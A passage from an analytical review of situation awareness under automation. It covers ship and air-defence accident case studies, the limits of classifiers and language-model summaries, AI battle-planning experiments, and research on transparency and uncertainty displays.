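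The wrong position then led to a wrong projection. The chief officer expected to pick up the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and at about 18:45 a radar target appeared at the expected time, bearing and distance. It was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the expected one. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. His reasoning was sound given the position on the map, and the coincidental radar match seemed to confirm it.

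The second officer, who took over at 20:00, had several more cues. Lookouts reported a yellow light and then high red lights, which were on Nantucket radio towers that ships in the traffic lanes can't normally see. He never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He had also reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6, which kept the island off the screen. Minutes before the grounding, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again he did nothing. When the ship suddenly veered, the master ran to the bridge, switched on the other radar at 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away.

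The NTSB wrote that the officers were in effect "sailing the map display". Lützhöft and Dekker object that the missed warnings look like warnings only in hindsight. They distinguish data that are available from data that people can observe while working. Their argument is convincing for the two small abbreviations, but less so for the missing buoy, which the officer was expecting and knew he had not seen. Lützhöft and Dekker suggest that, to him, reporting the buoy may have meant reporting that the ship had passed the buoy's position. If so, he had treated the display's prediction as an observation.

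The NTSB concluded that an autopilot that compared the GPS and Loran-C positions and sounded an alarm when they differed might have prevented the accident. Officers expected the two positions to differ by up to a mile near Bermuda. If the drift was steady, an alarm set at two miles would have sounded roughly four hours after the cable came loose, more than a day before the grounding. The existing depth alarm might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning if it had been set to the usual 3 metres, but someone had left it at zero.

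### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and combined the tracks with other information. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), and his team could compare the system's recorded data with what the crew remembered.

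The encounter lasted about seven minutes. The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with Iranian small boats. One of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment around the control room. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire 3 minutes 40 seconds after learning of a possible air threat.

The first error concerned the aircraft's identity. Ships send out a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF), and an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Aegis recorded only a Mode III code for this track, a type that both civilian and military aircraft use. But on a separate indicator, an operator also saw a reply in Mode II, a military type, and its code matched one that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14 fighters.

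The operator had selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield. But the indicator accepted replies only from a set range, which did not move with the track. It stayed on Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, for almost 90 seconds. The investigators thought the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground there, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The operator attributed that reply to the airliner. Automated trackers can make the same kind of association error, but in this case the operator made it, while the system's own track stayed correct.

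The operator announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, which put the crew's own mistake into the shared picture. The Vincennes crew also reported an F-14 to the task force commander, who had no usable data link to check the report. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the track was still labelled "F-14".

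The crew now believed the aircraft was part of the fight. It had taken off from a partly military airfield, was heading towards them and did not answer their warnings. They could expect an attacking aircraft to descend, and in the last minute several people believed this one was descending, although the recorded data showed a steady climb.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitudes that crew members recalled |
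| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 8,400 ft | 12,000 ft |
| 15 | 11,000 ft | 11,000 ft; 7,700 ft |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 ft | 10,000 ft and falling; 7,800 ft |
| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 ft | 7,000 ft |

Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people who are sure of what is happening unconsciously distort the evidence to fit. The investigators also thought that the operator reporting the descent might have confused range with altitude, or read out only ranges, which others took for altitudes. This is plausible because the airliner was at about 12,400 feet when it was 12 miles away. Someone who heard the ranges "eleven, ten, nine" as thousands of feet would have concluded that it was losing 1,000 feet per mile, the rate of descent the crew reported. At that rate, an aircraft at 11,000 feet and 11 miles would reach sea level at the ship. The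 two explanations are compatible, since people who expect an attack are less likely to question such a report.

Aegis had the correct altitude, but the crew wrongly reported a descent. The display made the error easier to miss because the large screens could not show altitude in real time. Rogers was concentrating on the boats and relied on spoken reports. His air-warfare adviser had a readout of the correct altitude directly in front of him but passed on the reports of a descent without checking it.

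The reviewing officers disagreed about how much this mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's information. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the report settled the decision, because an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would have counted as a possible threat anyway. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, noted the same aircraft at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat, which weakens Crowe's argument a little. But the aircraft was not heading for Sides, so its captain had less reason to worry.

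A little more automation could have caught both errors. Fogarty recommended that the Navy investigate making the IFF indicator follow the selected track, and consider showing altitude on the large screens. Crowe suggested displaying the words "ascending" or "descending". But more automation would not have revealed the pilot's intentions. Crowe also pointed out that Aegis was never advertised as able to identify aircraft types.

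### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a Royal Air Force Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

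The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Patriot system classified such missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the aircraft's IFF had also failed.

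The crew had about 60 seconds to decide, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004). According to a passage of the inquiry summary reposted in *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*, a thread on a pilots' forum, the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and did not have the widest available picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought a better picture would probably have helped them recognise the Tornado as friendly.

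The radar had found a real object, so the first error was in identifying it. Endsley treats identity as part of perception, but here the machine made the mistake and the crew accepted it. The label then changed what the descent meant, because an aircraft coming down near its own base is probably landing, while a missile on the same path is about to hit something. The inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited, but they had a strong reason not to wait because they expected a missile to hit them within a minute.

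In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the F/A-18 was lost after a false ballistic-missile track appeared on the operators' screens. They ordered the launchers to be made ready, apparently without realizing that the system was in automatic mode and would fire once they were ready. The first error was again one of perception, since there was no missile. The operators also failed to foresee what the system would do.

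The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. According to SpaceNews, it found that the systems had too much autonomy and that operators should have had more say in choosing targets. It also criticized poor combat identification and the inability to combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors. These findings support giving the machine less authority but fusing more data. Giving operators more say would not have been enough to save the Tornado, because the Patriot crew could have held fire but had little information that contradicted the label.

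The Army also blamed training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing which said that Patriot officers had focused mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that "some skills necessary to maintain situational awareness have atrophied". This resembles the skill decay that researchers have struggled to demonstrate, but the briefing attributes it to what the officers practised, not to their use of automation. The briefing also recommended better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to aircraft.

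### Hindsight and the missing successes

Investigators know the outcome, so they can pick out the one light or line of text that mattered from everything else that competed for attention. They also depend on memory. One operator on the Vincennes recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the investigators matched to the airliner's altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missile hit. Without the ship's tapes, that memory might have passed for evidence that the airliner was descending before it was hit. In the first public account, Crowe said that the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

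The tapes preserved the Aegis tracks, but investigators could not recover what Rogers and his senior advisers did at their consoles. On the Royal Majesty, the only evidence of what the officers looked at was what they remembered and were willing to say.

Assigning errors to levels also takes judgement. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, reproduces Endsley's classification of 14 aviation accidents. It lists perception errors in 12, comprehension errors in 7 and projection errors in only 2, both of which also involved perception errors. This fits the idea that projection errors usually begin with a mistaken picture of the present. But projection errors may also be harder to find, because flight recorders don't store what a pilot expected to happen.

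Accident reports also rarely count how often the same system worked. The Defense Science Board pointed out that the Iraq war involved 41,000 coalition sorties and about 60 Patriot fire units, so the batteries had millions of opportunities to observe friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two shootdowns would be a rate of one per million. The Patriots also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles. These figures don't show how many friendly aircraft the crews would have shot down, or how many missiles they would have missed, if they had classified every track themselves. Similarly, the Royal Majesty had sailed with its integrated bridge for three years, but the accident report doesn't count the times the map kept it off a shoal.

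## What learned models and language models change

The machines on the Royal Majesty and in the Patriot shootdowns followed rules that people had written. Designers had set the ship's position alarm at 200 metres and listed the features that marked an anti-radiation missile, so investigators could identify the rule that failed. Newer systems learn most of their rules from examples, and some report their conclusions in ordinary sentences. They can take in far more material, but it is harder to tell why they reached a conclusion or how much of it rests on observation.

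| System | What goes in | What the officer sees | How it tends to fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based fusion | Sensor readings, a motion model and thresholds set by designers | A track with a label | The rule does not fit the case |
| Learned detector or classifier | Images, radar returns or records of past traffic | A box or label, sometimes with a score | It gives an unfamiliar object a familiar label with high confidence |
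| Language model | Tracks, reports, messages and the officer's question | A summary or an answer | It invents a detail or omits an important one |
| Forecast or plan generator | The current picture, goals and data on equipment | Possible futures or courses of action | An option looks sound but would not work |

### Learned detectors and classifiers

To build a classifier, engineers show a neural network many labelled examples and adjust its parameters until its labels match theirs. The network can pick up combinations of shape, texture and movement that nobody would think to write into a rule. Given a new image, it calculates a score s for each type it knows and usually converts the scores into probabilities:

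pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).

Suppose the harbour camera's network was trained to recognise only fishing boats, ferries and tankers, and an uncrewed attack boat appears. The network gives it scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the three types, and the display reads "fishing boat, 94%". The probabilities for the three types have to add up to 100%, so the network can't output "none of these". The 94% means only that the image looks much more like a fishing boat than like a ferry or a tanker.

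A score can also mislead when the object is familiar but its type is more or less common than in the training data. Hostile boats are rare, so engineers might train a network on equal numbers of hostile and harmless ones. If it then gives a boat a 90% chance of being hostile, the evidence has raised the odds ninefold, from 1:1 to 9:1. In a harbour where one small boat in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 9:999, or a probability of 0.9%. Engineers can correct the score if they know the local rate, but they have no similarly easy correction for a type of boat that nobody has photographed.

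An officer who doubted the rule-based classifier's label "hostile" could look up the three observations behind it, but a neural network doesn't provide such a list. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that emergency clinicians who can't see why a system gave an answer will find it hard to notice when its assumptions conflict with the facts.

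### Summaries that look complete

A language model learns from text to predict which words come next. The officer can give it tracks, patrol reports and radio transcripts and ask for a summary. Because it produces likely wording, it can fluently state something that its inputs don't contain, such as that a patrol confirmed the boat's name. The officer can catch this fabrication by checking the patrol's report, but an omission is harder to catch because nothing on the screen prompts a check.

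*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) measured how much such summaries leave out. Two language models wrote 261 usable situation reports on five disasters from samples of up to 400 social media posts a day. Kumar compared these with 121 professional humanitarian reports, using 15 kinds of information that professionals normally include, such as casualties, access and funding. For Cyclone Idai in 2019, the best set of machine reports scored 0.827 out of 1 for completeness and the professional reports scored 0.821, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three of the four language models used as judges ranked the professional reports first. One of the four judges had also written some of the machine reports.

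By that measure, the machine reports were nearly as complete as the professional ones. But for the three disasters with the most data, the machine reports contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. For deaths, injuries and missing people, the share ranged from 13% to 52%.

Fabrication does not seem to have been the main problem. Between 85% and 90% of the machine reports' figures also appeared in that day's posts, and a manual check confirmed 24 of 25 such matches. Most official figures were not in the posts. Automatic matching found 14% to 20% of them, but many of those matches were coincidences. If the error rates from Kumar's manual checks apply to all the matches, the true share was about 11%, so even a perfect summary of the posts would have missed most of the official figures. The posts were a sample of English-language tweets, and other sources might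 have supplied more.

The machine reports also included their date, issuing organisation and update number less often than the professional reports did. For the harbour officer, a missing time could matter more than a missing figure. At 10 m/s, a boat covers 12 km in 20 minutes, so a report with no time that places the boat 10 km away may describe one that has already arrived.

Asking another language model to rate a summary may not reveal these gaps. Kumar found that a language model's general quality ratings rose with completeness for one disaster and fell for the other two, but none of these correlations was statistically significant after correction. The study didn't include readers who had to act on the reports, so it doesn't show how often people would notice what was missing.

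Answers to questions can fail in a similar way, because many systems retrieve a few documents and answer from those. Suppose the officer asks whether anyone has reported suspicious boats, and the system retrieves the ten most similar entries from a log of 300. It may miss one that reads "small craft, no lights, stopped near outer buoy" and wrongly answer "none reported" because the ten retrieved entries don't mention any suspicious boats.

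### Generated plans

Software can also propose what to do. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which companies' AI tools and military staff worked on the same simulated problems. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* reports that in the second experiment, staff using traditional methods produced three attack plans in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who gave these figures, said the AI plans were not necessarily all viable.

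TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts Claude's caution with a more enthusiastic official press release issued days earlier. The Department of War reported that two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy on par with people's. That is about 300 solutions per problem. In one case only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, although a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%. At 70%, 90 of every 300 solutions would be invalid, and an officer who spent 30 seconds checking each solution would need two and a half hours to check all 300.

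In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force public affairs article, Henley reports that AI tools in the third experiment generated plans in under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. The organisers saw no fabricated output, though they had to add the effects of weather by hand because the simulation did not fully include it.

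The people were at a disadvantage, however. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had chosen unfamiliar problems, put the participants under time pressure and used unclassified data instead of real data. The developers of the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance beforehand. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. The result is good evidence that a well-prepared tool can plan quickly from material that people struggle to absorb in an hour. Neither account covers whether the participants understood the situation better after using the tools.

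### When one sentence covers all three levels

A conventional display shows an observation, an interpretation and a forecast in different forms, such as a symbol, a label and a line. A language model might instead write: "A fishing boat is heading west at 19 knots and will pass 1 km clear of the site." The heading and speed come from radar, "fishing boat" is a classifier's guess, and "will pass" assumes that the boat never turns. The sentence presents all three as facts. If the officer later learns that the boat isn't a fishing boat, they can't tell whether the forecast still holds, because the assumption of a steady course may have depended on that label.

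As with a displayed forecast, an officer could answer test questions correctly by remembering that one sentence, without having connected any of the facts. Here, this applies to questions at all three levels.

Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, discuss AI systems that plan and act over many steps. They warn that coherent output can hide weak evidence, and that updates, new tools or stored memories can change how a system behaves from one session to the next. An officer may have learned over a year that the harbour summary tends to leave out small craft, and an update could then make that knowledge obsolete. Lou and colleagues also argue that a person and such a system may not keep agreeing about what will happen, because the system can revise its plan midway. Their paper is conceptual and does not test these claims.

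Hou and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe a more direct threat to projection. A system that recommends one step at a time can replace a clinician's own understanding of how a patient's condition will develop, and can obscure how uncertain its recommendations are in cases unlike its training data. In their own study, they interviewed 25 emergency clinicians in the United States, whose concerns included reliability and professional autonomy, but they did not measure awareness.

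### The cyber alert study

*Integrating Perception, Comprehension, and Projection for Alert Validation* (Karunasingha, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system built around Endsley's three levels for security analysts, who receive far more alerts than they can investigate. For perception, one program monitors activity on a computer and raises alerts. For comprehension, a second program reconstructs the events leading up to each alert and divides them into small summary graphs. For projection, the system extends those graphs to cover what happens afterwards. A learned model then ranks the alerts by how likely they are to belong to an attack.

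The study used recordings of attacks on two computer systems, CADETS and THEIA, and involved no analysts. The model was trained on recordings from some days and tested on those from another. The CADETS test day had seven alerts from real attacks, and the percentages imply that the THEIA test day had four.

| Recording and evidence used | Attack alerts in top 5 | In top 10 | In top 20 | Average position |
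| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CADETS, events up to the alert | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 13.6 |
| CADETS, plus the next 60 minutes | 3 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 12.6 |
| THEIA, events up to the alert | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 22.0 |
| THEIA, plus the next 40 minutes | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 8.5 |

Karunasingha and colleagues conclude that comprehension consistently helped and that projection helped only at some time horizons. The data do not fully support the first conclusion, because the alerts alone were unranked and so gave perception no score to compare with. The study instead compared the learned model with simpler anomaly scores calculated from the same reconstructed events. On THEIA, the model put three attack alerts in the top five, while the simpler scores put none there. This shows that the ranking method mattered, but not how much the reconstruction added to the original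 alerts.

For its "projection", the system in this study used events recorded in the 40 or 60 minutes after the alert, so it was not forecasting. An analyst would have to wait to see those events. In the harbour example, this would be like improving the assessment of the boat by watching where it went. Such a test can show which future information would be worth predicting, but not whether a machine can predict it.

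The large improvement on THEIA also depends on only four alerts. Without the later events, three of them ranked in the top five, and the average position of 22 means the fourth ranked about 80th. Adding the later events moved the fourth into the top 20 but pushed at least one of the other three below tenth. An analyst with time for only five alerts would have found fewer attacks with the later events than without them.

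### Experiments with people

Many studies of AI and situation awareness do not test people's awareness. *State-of-the-Art in Human-Centric Studies* (Salmela, Okkonen and Heikkiniemi, 2025), a review of research on security work, screened 724 articles down to 135 and then discarded 95, mainly because they evaluated only the AI model. In the final 39, uses of the word "prediction" fell from 339 in articles from 2017 to 2020 to 173 in those from 2021 to 2024, while uses of "sensor" rose from 170 to 407. Salmela and colleagues suggest that research may have moved from projecting events towards supporting perception and comprehension. Word counts are a crude measure, but such a shift would help explain why evidence on projection is so scarce.

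One of the better recent experiments, *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), shows that people can act on more problems without getting a better picture of the situation. In it, 114 people watched 24 changing readings from four simulated drones and clicked any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds, and a briefing beforehand covered either most or few of the problems to come. One voice assistant described problems in full, in order, until it ran out of speaking time. The other, a planning program rather than a language model, took account of what the listener already knew. It might say just "battery low" to someone who expected a particular drone's battery to fail, and use the time saved to announce something else.

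Participants with the planner caught 85.8% of the problems, and the others caught 78.5%. The gain came mostly from scenes where the briefing had covered little. The planner announced 83% of the problems that arose late. The other assistant announced none of them because it had used up its time. The planner chose different problems as well as shorter wording, so the result doesn't show how much the brevity itself helped. An assistant that spoke in full but put the unexpected problems first might have done nearly as well.

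After each scene, participants marked which readings they thought had been critical. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate. Perhaps the planner prompted correct clicks without helping people build a picture of the scene, or they built one and then forgot it. Das and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, a harbour officer finishing a watch would have less to pass on to the next officer.

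In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied how people respond to wrong advice. They had 236 West Point cadets identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, then gave them a second opinion, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and let them change their answers. A comparison group of 702 people of similar age and education had done the same task in 2022. When the advice was wrong and came from the AI, cadets switched to it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2% of the time. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but the two groups also differed in other ways, and the cadets did the task three years later.

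Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably far too high. It is based on nearly as many trials as there were easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that it includes trials in which people's first answer was already right and they had no reason to change it.

*Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025) asked 66 people about all three levels of awareness while they worked with robot vehicles. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided 92 people in a simulated chemical control room into four groups, one of which had AI decision support. *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) ran a small pilot in which seven people tried an assistant that interprets images and text from a drone.

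| Study | What it measured | Level of awareness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Das and colleagues | Problems caught, and beliefs about which readings were critical | Mostly perception |
| Kahn and colleagues | Changes to an aircraft's identification after advice | Perception |
| *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* | Answers to questions at each level, added into one score | All three combined |
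| *Managing the unexpected* | Performance, workload and decision-making | No separate level |
| *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* | Self-rated workload and confidence | No separate level |

None of these studies appears to have tested unaided projection. Das and colleagues asked participants before each scene which readings would become critical, but the briefing had just told them about some of those readings, so the question largely tested memory.

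### Military systems in use

Armed forces are already using such systems. The best documented is the US military's Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other machine learning to combine data and help identify targets. *Coalition Operations*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes Maven as broadly deployed across US commands. Kahn and colleagues report that Ukraine uses Delta and other systems to combine battlefield sensor data and provide recommendations, and that Israel has used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza.

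Supporters have a good argument that these systems can widen awareness. According to CSET, coalition staff have had to track the restrictions each country places on its forces in "enormous spreadsheets", and language barriers have contributed to near-fatal incidents. Software that translates messages, applies rules on sharing information and puts allied forces on one map gives commanders facts they might otherwise not see in time. These are mainly gains in perception, and CSET based its findings on use cases without testing what commanders know.

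Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. They also cite press reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. The staffing comparison spans two decades of change in sensors and networks as well as AI. Both figures measure the speed of the work rather than how well people understood the situation.

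Critics' claims also need checking. In a commentary, *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) lists seven cases in which he says AI or automation contributed to harm. One is the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which he attributes to wrong coordinates from a gunship's targeting system. Even if he is right, that is not a failure of a learned model. He also gives Lavender a false-positive rate of 10% to 20%. Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on Lavender's targets were probably wrong, and that its use reflected the confidence level commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the commanders made the same kind of choice as the harbour designers who labelled a boat "hostile" at 20%.

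How the time saved affects projection depends largely on who gets to use it. If headquarters responds to faster summaries by expecting the patrol launch to leave ten minutes sooner, the harbour officer has no more time to think ahead than before.

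## Designs and training meant to keep people anticipating

The time that automation saves helps people anticipate only if they use it to think ahead. Some remedies give the officer better information for making projections, while others add a reason to make them. Most tests measure what people know while the aid is on, so they provide little evidence about what those people could work out without it.

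### Transparency

A transparent system shows the operator how it is working. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, asks designers to make clear what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory had turned a similar idea into a scheme in 2014. It adds information in three steps, meant to support perception, comprehension and projection in turn. A harbour system that followed it might show:

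- **Current state and goals:** "Tracking the boat by radar only. Camera contact lost."
- **Reasoning:** "Labelled passing traffic because its course clears the site by 1 km."
- **Expected outcome and uncertainty:** "Closest approach in 1,000 seconds. Position then uncertain by about 510 m."

The scheme is mainly about awareness of the machine. An officer could correctly predict that the system will keep classifying the boat as passing traffic, yet never consider that the boat might turn. The last step also displays a forecast, so an officer who answers a question about the future correctly may be remembering the display rather than anticipating.

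*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments on transparency, nearly half based on Chen's scheme. Nine studies measured SA.

| Task | What transparency added | Effect on SA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Watching a robot that accompanies soldiers (three studies) | In the study that found a benefit: hazards, constraints and uncertainty | Better comprehension and projection in one study, no effect in two |
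| Planning helicopter and drone missions | Reasoning, expected outcomes and uncertainty | Better on SAGAT, no effect on SART |
| Supervising drones (two studies) | Flight paths, and messages about what the drone could do | Better |
| Running a simulated nuclear plant (one study, three experiments) | What the automation was doing, and in one experiment why equipment had failed | Better on SART in that experiment, no effect in the others |
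| Guiding a robot round a track | The purpose of each turn | No effect |
| Monitoring a self-driving vehicle | More information about the vehicle's actions | No effect |

Extra information may help only when people could not have guessed it. Nuclear operators rated their awareness higher when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed, but not in the experiment where the system reported only what had failed. The robot already announced that it was turning because of an obstacle, so adding that the turn was meant to avoid a collision gave people almost no new information.

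Workload rose in only two of the 17 studies. In one, people's eyes rested on the display for longer. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the researchers attributed to the extra reading. But the third nuclear experiment put the new information on separate screens, and operators then detected fewer deviations in the plant. Twelve of the 17 studies tested people without expertise in the task. Only one of the nine studies in the table reported a gain in projection by itself.

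Two later experiments tested ship navigators, whose work is closer to the harbour officer's. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret the output of an automatic collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. More transparency improved awareness without adding workload, and kept comprehension of the system's reasoning from falling in complex traffic. However, navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when it also displayed the reasons for them.

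Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, used SAGAT to test students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers of information that supported projection, but the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers saw a tendency towards passive decision-making. This is a concern for the harbour because a well-explained forecast may be even easier to accept without thinking than an unexplained one.

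The evidence that transparency improves performance is mixed. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found that people shown more of an agent's reasoning generally got better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) also found more accurate use of advice, and benefits for decision time and workload. But Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. That average may not mean much, because "transparency" covers anything from a battery icon to a full account of a plan.

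### Ranges, several futures and raw reports

Showing a range around a forecast, or several forecasts, should protect projection by keeping other outcomes in view. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) lists the options for displaying hurricane tracks. A designer can merge all the forecasts into one cone, draw each path separately, or summarize the spread and add a few typical or extreme paths.

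A cone shows measurement error well, because the boat is most likely to be near the middle, but it shows uncertainty about the boat's intentions badly. If the boat has two likely paths, a cone wide enough for both also covers the water between them, where the boat probably won't go.

Kirschenbaum (2014) found that people performed a spatial task more accurately when the display showed uncertainty as an area or shape. The improvement was significant only for non-experts, who did almost as well as experts when using that display. *Automation Transparency* reports a driving-simulator study in which telling drivers how uncertain the system was helped them adjust their trust and gain awareness.

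Showing uncertainty can also make people assume the worst. In the air-defence task in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario* (2014), participants who saw the uncertainty were more likely to call aircraft hostile or suspect, although they took no longer to decide. On a ship like the Vincennes, that tendency could lead a crew to shoot down an airliner. A display that marks an aircraft's identity as uncertain should therefore also show how common harmless traffic is.

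Raw reports mainly protect perception and comprehension, but they also give an officer a basis for projection if the fused picture is wrong. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes a test with 48 people who had air traffic control experience. A conflict-resolution aid worked perfectly for several blocks, then recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a second conflict. Half of the participants also had a vertical display of aircraft heights, which the standard radar view shows poorly. The display greatly reduced the harm from the first failure, improved SAGAT scores and slightly improved routine performance.

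This experiment is probably the best evidence for any of the display remedies, because it measured what happened when the automation gave bad advice. But the vertical display was still correct, so, as Wickens points out, the experiment did not test a failure of automation that supports awareness, which is the failure that matters most for data fusion. If the harbour's "raw" view drew on the same faulty tracks as the fused picture, it would be as useless as the Royal Majesty's second position estimate.

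Disagreement between sensors is worth showing only when it exceeds their normal errors. For the harbour's radar and camera, the normal gap has a standard deviation of 316 m. Suppose the system compares the two once a minute for each of thirty vessels, or 1,800 times an hour, and the errors are independent from one minute to the next.

| Gap that triggers a split symbol | False alarms |
| --- | --- |
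| 632 m (2 standard deviations) | About 82 an hour |
| 949 m (3 standard deviations) | About 5 an hour |
| 1,265 m (4 standard deviations) | About one every 9 hours |

The last setting would still catch the gap of 1,500 m that the single symbol hid.

Block (2013), in *Reducing Cognitive Load Using Adaptive Uncertainty Visualization*, notes that showing the causes of uncertainty informs a decision but uses attention the operator may need elsewhere. One way to reduce this demand is to give a narrower explanation. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, propose giving navigators who supervise automated ships contrastive explanations, which state why the system chose one manoeuvre over another. In the harbour example, the system might display "passing traffic rather than approaching, because it has held its course for eight minutes". The officer then has the alternative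 in mind and knows that a change of course would support it.

### Changing the division of work

Another remedy is to vary how much of the task is automated. Adaptive automation adjusts the level itself, for example when it detects high workload, while adaptable automation lets the operator choose. Both are meant to keep people involved in the task, which should protect perception and comprehension first, and projection indirectly.

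In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave people back an automated monitoring task for ten minutes in the middle of a session. People were better at detecting failures after the automation resumed. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, used recordings of brain activity to decide when to make such changes. Fourteen professional air traffic controllers worked once with automation fixed at a high level and once with a system that returned some tasks to them when their vigilance fell. By the end, vigilance had dropped 49.9% with fixed automation and 21.4% with the adaptive system. Controllers also looked at newly arrived aircraft sooner with the adaptive system.

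The researchers judged the changes mainly by the same recording of brain activity that triggered them, and they could not measure the controllers' performance. They also had no condition with randomly timed changes, so the extra work may have kept the controllers alert regardless of when they got it.

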